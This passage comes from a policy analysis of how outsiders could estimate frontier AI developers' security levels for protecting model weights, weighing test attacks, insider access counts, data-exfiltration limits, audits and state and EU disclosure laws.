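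These figures are so close that feasibility should decide where to look first. Strong developers are easier to assess because they publish more and can more easily pay for outside tests. Starting with them also saves work on average, because there is a 35% chance that the strong developer is at SL2, which would rule out a two-level gap without an assessment of the weak one. Starting with the weak developer has only a 10% chance of settling the question.

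The analyst can narrow the estimate without knowing either developer's exact level. Learning only whether the strong developer is at SL3 or above removes 31% of the variance, and learning only whether the weak one is at SL1 removes 35%. Learning both removes 85%. Learning whether the strong developer has reached SL4 removes only 14%.

The next table ranks six observations from most to least useful. The order is a judgement because nobody has good figures for the last two columns.

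| Observation | Levels it would separate | Chance that outsiders get it soon | Difficulty of faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test attack with a stated budget | Any two neighbours, depending on the budget | Moderate for leading developers, low for others | High, if the testers choose their own methods |
| Number of people and machines able to read the weights | Mainly SL2 from SL3 | Moderate | Low, unless someone checks |
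| Audit against RAND's list of measures | SL1 from SL2, and less reliably SL2 from SL3 | Low at first, better from 2028 | High for a deep audit, low for a quick one |
| Whether a Chinese developer holds strong unreleased models | None, but it affects which companies count | Moderate | Low, because a secret model is easy to hide |
| Limits on data leaving the servers | Mainly SL3 from SL4 | Low | High, if an outsider measures them |
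| Confirmed theft by a known attacker | Any, depending on the attacker | Very low | High |

### Attacking the weights on purpose

A test attack is the most direct evidence of which attackers a company can stop. A test with a $10,000 budget would help separate SL1 from SL2, and one with a $1 million budget would help separate SL2 from SL3. Testing for SL4 would take about $10 million and help that only a government can give.

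A single test provides much less information than a certain answer would. Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 million attack fails 30% of the time against a developer at SL2, 80% at SL3 and 95% at SL4. If the attack fails against the strong developer, the chance of a two-level gap rises from 36.5% to 48%. If it succeeds, the chance falls to 17%. On average, the test removes about 10% of the variance, a third of what a certain answer to the same question would remove.

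The test is worth even less if the company can fake the result. If it could get half of the successful attacks reported as failures, perhaps by declaring awkward methods out of bounds afterwards, the test would remove only about 4% of the uncertainty. Outsiders should also give more weight to a test if the company promised before it began to publish the result, because otherwise they will mostly hear about the tests that went well.

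Repeating the test with an independent team helps. With the same figures, one failed attack lowers the probability that the strong developer is at SL2 from 35% to 16%, and a second lowers it to 7%. The second team should use different methods, because two teams that try the same ones are not independent.

Defenses against insiders need a separate test. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that American spy agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and trickery, and would sometimes start with an employee's login. He argues that commercial testers can't copy the methods of states. That is a good reason to involve government in SL4 testing, but a commercial team with an ordinary researcher's login could probably test the insider half of SL3 quite well.

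Testers also lack a common standard, so surviving an expert attack can mean very different things at two companies. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects in AI security. Specifications for top-tier test attacks, matched to particular kinds of attacker, came second for cost-effectiveness. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the recommendation could bring it business. RAND had independent reviewers check for that bias. The recommendation still seems right, because nobody can translate a test result into a security level without knowing the attack's budget and starting access.

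The cheapest test, a $10,000 attack, would also be the most useful one for a weakly protected developer. It would help show whether the developer is at SL1, and knowing that would remove 35% of the variance in the estimate. But attacking a company without permission is a crime, and a badly protected one has little to gain from agreeing. A bug bounty could partly solve this problem by inviting anyone to try to steal a dummy file stored beside the real weights, so the testers would never hold a working copy of the model.

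### How many people could copy the weights

A company could quickly and easily publish the number of people who can read its weights. The figure would help distinguish SL2 from SL3, where the published evidence on the leading developers is weakest. If several hundred people could copy the weights without anyone's approval, SL3 would be very unlikely. If only 20 could, SL3 would be plausible, though it would also require the company to keep out criminal gangs.

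The count should include everyone able to copy the file, even an administrator who could grant himself access but has never done so. A company that counted only people with standing permission could honestly report a small number and still be exposed to many insiders.

The number of machines that hold the weights also matters, because each additional machine could be misconfigured. If a company can't produce this number, that is evidence about its security, because it can't guard copies it doesn't know about.

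Both figures are easy to fake, but American state law gives companies some reason to be honest. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Lying about a limit of 50 people would therefore be riskier if the company had written that limit into its framework. New York's version of the law will carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Those sums are tiny for a frontier developer, so the embarrassment of getting caught is probably the stronger deterrent.

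### Slow exits and the SL5 standard

Limits on outgoing data exploit the size of the weights. The time a thief needs to copy them over a network is

time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection

A hypothetical 4-terabyte model would take about 53 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. At 1 megabit a second it would take just over a year, which gives the company much longer to notice. A thief who first compressed the model to a quarter of its size would still need about three months.

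RAND asks for hardware limits of this kind at SL4, so they mainly help to show whether any company has reached that level. A company without them could still be at SL3, and if a researcher can walk out with a disk, a company could have the limits and still be at SL2. They are fairly hard to fake, since an auditor can try to send a large file through the connection and time it.

The most detailed plan for such limits is the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. In their design, researchers work and run experiments on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network are "weight enclaves," small groups of machines that hold the weights and run only tested and signed code. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Critical operations on the protected models need two people's approval,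 and the staff with the most access go through the most thorough of five tiers of vetting.

This first version (0.1) covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with better built-in protection. The authors want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. They don't yet know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The acknowledgements list security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic, but this doesn't imply that they endorse the draft or that either company follows it.

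The draft suggests evidence that outsiders could look for, such as shielded buildings. These are expensive and slow to build, so a company is unlikely to put one up for show. However, they would indicate where a company might be in 2029 and do little to separate SL2 from SL3 today. Evidence of weaker security is easier to find. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the cap may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the machines have to exchange so much data. A developer that announces such training probably has no tight cap around its weights, which would be strong evidence against SL5 and weaker evidence against SL4.

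Government standards may eventually cover some of the same ground. In July 2026 America's National Institute of Standards and Technology published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) on threats and security gaps in data centres built for AI. The comment period closed in September.

### Audits and how far to trust them

An audit against RAND's list of measures would separate SL1 from SL2 fairly well. It would separate SL2 from SL3 less clearly, and the higher levels much less clearly, where experts disagree about which measures work. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance.

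An audit's value depends on how much the auditors see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The first four columns below summarise the proposal, and the last is an inference about weight security.

| Assurance level | Time and access | Rough cost | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 | What it could show about weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
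| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; one system, through its interface, plus a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Glaring failures only |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, some logs, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Whether SL1 or SL2 is more likely; some evidence on SL3 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | A good lower bound at SL2 or SL3 |
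| AAL-4 | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | The same, even if the company tries to deceive the auditors |

An assurance level describes how confident the auditors are, whereas a security level describes how well a company can protect its weights. For example, auditors could be very sure, at AAL-3, that a company was at SL1.

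The authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 would do little to narrow the gap, because auditors at that level accept most of what the company tells them, and examining one system doesn't show how well the weights are protected everywhere they are held. The December 2026 reviews, which Anthropic says were done without access to its internal systems, could hardly count as more than AAL-1.

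AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an audit becomes useful for estimating how secure a developer is. Under the proposal, auditors at that level should be able to detect failures of basic security controls and differences between a company's policy and what its staff do. They would still miss problems in places they didn't sample, such as a forgotten server with a spare copy of the weights. An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as a $1 million test attack, and the two work well together because auditors can find missing controls that the attackers never tested, while attackers can show whether the controls work.

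Audit findings can also go out of date, for example if a company finishes an audit in May and opens a new data centre in June. The paper proposes that each finding lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, which would make it much easier to compare two developers on the same date.

An auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient, so at AAL-3 the fees would have to come from someone else. Until then, a favorable result from an auditor that the company chose and paid should carry somewhat less weight.

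### A theft, or a hidden Chinese model

A confirmed theft of model weights would narrow the estimate more than most tests could, provided outsiders knew who did it and how. A theft by one amateur with $1,000 would suggest that the company fell short even of SL1. A theft by a lone professional with $10,000 would suggest SL1 or below, one by a criminal gang or an ordinary insider SL2 or below, and one by a spy agency on a routine operation SL3 or below. One success doesn't prove that the attacker would usually succeed, but it is much stronger evidence than a break-in that didn't reach the weights.

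Such a theft is also hard to fake, since if the thief publishes the weights, anyone can compare the model's answers with those of the original. But analysts can't produce this evidence themselves, and they may not hear about a theft that does happen, because skilled thieves keep quiet and the company may have no legal duty to tell the public.

Learning whether a Chinese developer has a strong unreleased model would determine whether that company belongs in the comparison, but wouldn't by itself change any company's security level. Suppose, for illustration, that Moonshot and DeepSeek dropped out and the weakest remaining company had a 25% chance of being at SL1, 60% at SL2 and 15% at SL3. The chance of a two-level gap between it and the illustrative strong developer would fall from 36.5% to 22%.

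Outsiders can get some of this evidence by watching releases. A company that sells access to a closed model, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max, has secret weights. A company that always publishes its weights within two weeks of launch probably has a secret new model for part of the year, since it has to finish and test each one before launch. A model kept purely for internal research would leave little trace, so releases are much better evidence that a secret model exists than that none does.

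### What the law makes visible

By October 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with its AI Act. None of these rules requires a company to publish a security level.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets about weight security | When a weight theft must be reported |
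|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use since August 2025 | At most a summary | Within five days, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A framework, with redactions | Within 15 days, to the state, if it causes death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A more detailed framework, with redactions | Within 72 hours, to the state, if it causes death or injury |
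| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | A framework and a summary of the yearly audit | Not the part of this law that bears on the estimate |

Outsiders could learn a lot from the Security Goals that signatories of the EU code must set, but the full documents go to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and they may leave out details whose release would weaken their security. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026, so its officials may now know much more about some developers than the public does. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

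SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), requires large developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased weights against outsiders and their own staff. They may redact whatever would harm their cybersecurity or reveal trade secrets, but must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. A company can therefore comply with a few general paragraphs that would fit SL1 as well as SL3.

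New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in its amended form on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, is slightly stricter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). The extra detail may not reach the public. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes redaction rules, similar to California's, for the reports that accompany new models, and a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expected companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than those reports.

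New York is at least preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened registration for large developers in November, and the attorney general announced an AI unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Under the theft clause in California's and New York's incident rules, a stolen model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The EU code has no such condition for a serious theft of weights. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records law, and their yearly summaries (from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York) will be anonymous, so they can't lower any named company's placement.

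These laws may also miss the companies at the bottom of the range. California and New York require a published framework only from developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but a start-up such as Moonshot may not. The EU's strictest duties have no revenue test and usually apply above 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

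Illinois has come closest to requiring the kind of evidence that would narrow the estimate. Its governor signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits. Wilson Sonsini explains that auditors will get unredacted versions of what the company published, although the company may set confidentiality rules for the auditors.

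However, the audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. A pass would tell us most about a company whose framework names a security level or a class of attacker. Google DeepMind's does, so an audit could in principle confirm that the company meets its own "Security Level 2+," although the framework consists largely of recommendations, which might be hard to audit. OpenAI's High standard names no attacker, so a clean audit would leave OpenAI's security level almost as uncertain as before.

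AEI's report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against writing RAND's 2024 lists into law, but not against requiring companies to name the attackers they can stop. That disclosure would stay meaningful even as the necessary defences changed.

### Publishing the conclusion and withholding the details

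Security staff have good reasons to dislike disclosure. A thief who knows which activities set off an alarm can avoid them, and one who knows which machines hold the weights can target them. Even publishing only a rating can do harm, because announcing that a company is at SL1 could attract criminals who were unsure where to start. Amateurs and gangs would probably gain the most from disclosure, since a leading spy agency can already find out a good deal for itself.

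However, most of the details that would be harmful to disclose do little to narrow the estimate. An analyst wants to know which attackers a company can stop, and can use a trustworthy answer without knowing the alarm settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators get the full version. Similarly, Illinois will require developers to publish a "high-level summary" of each audit within 30 days, starting in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

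An audit summary that says only "The company substantially complied with its framework" is too short to help place the company on RAND's scale. A good summary would give the date, the models and locations covered, the strongest class of attacker that the company could probably stop, whether that included insiders, and how much access the auditors had. Those facts would be of very little use to a thief, but they would remove most of an analyst's uncertainty about where the company falls on the scale.

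Low ratings are harder to handle. Under the audit proposal, companies would have a chance to fix problems before publication, so that the report doesn't point attackers to weaknesses they can still exploit. The published rating would then describe the company's security after the repairs. If every developer fixed problems this way, the published gap would probably be smaller than the gap the auditors originally found, so the summary should say whether the rating changed during the audit.

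The public would still have to trust the auditor, though a regulator with the full report could check the reasoning and a second auditor could repeat part of the work. Relying on the audit would be worse than having full disclosure, but much better than guessing from policies and leaks.

Secrecy hurts the companies too. AI Lab Watch points out that a developer can't simply prove how secure it is, so each will reasonably worry that its rivals are neglecting security. Strong security slows research, and a company is less likely to accept the delay if it thinks nobody else has. If OpenAI had used the clause in its 2025 policy that let it weaken its safeguards, it would have had to share information showing that it was still more protective than its rival. Without an outside auditor, it is hard to see what information would have convinced anyone.
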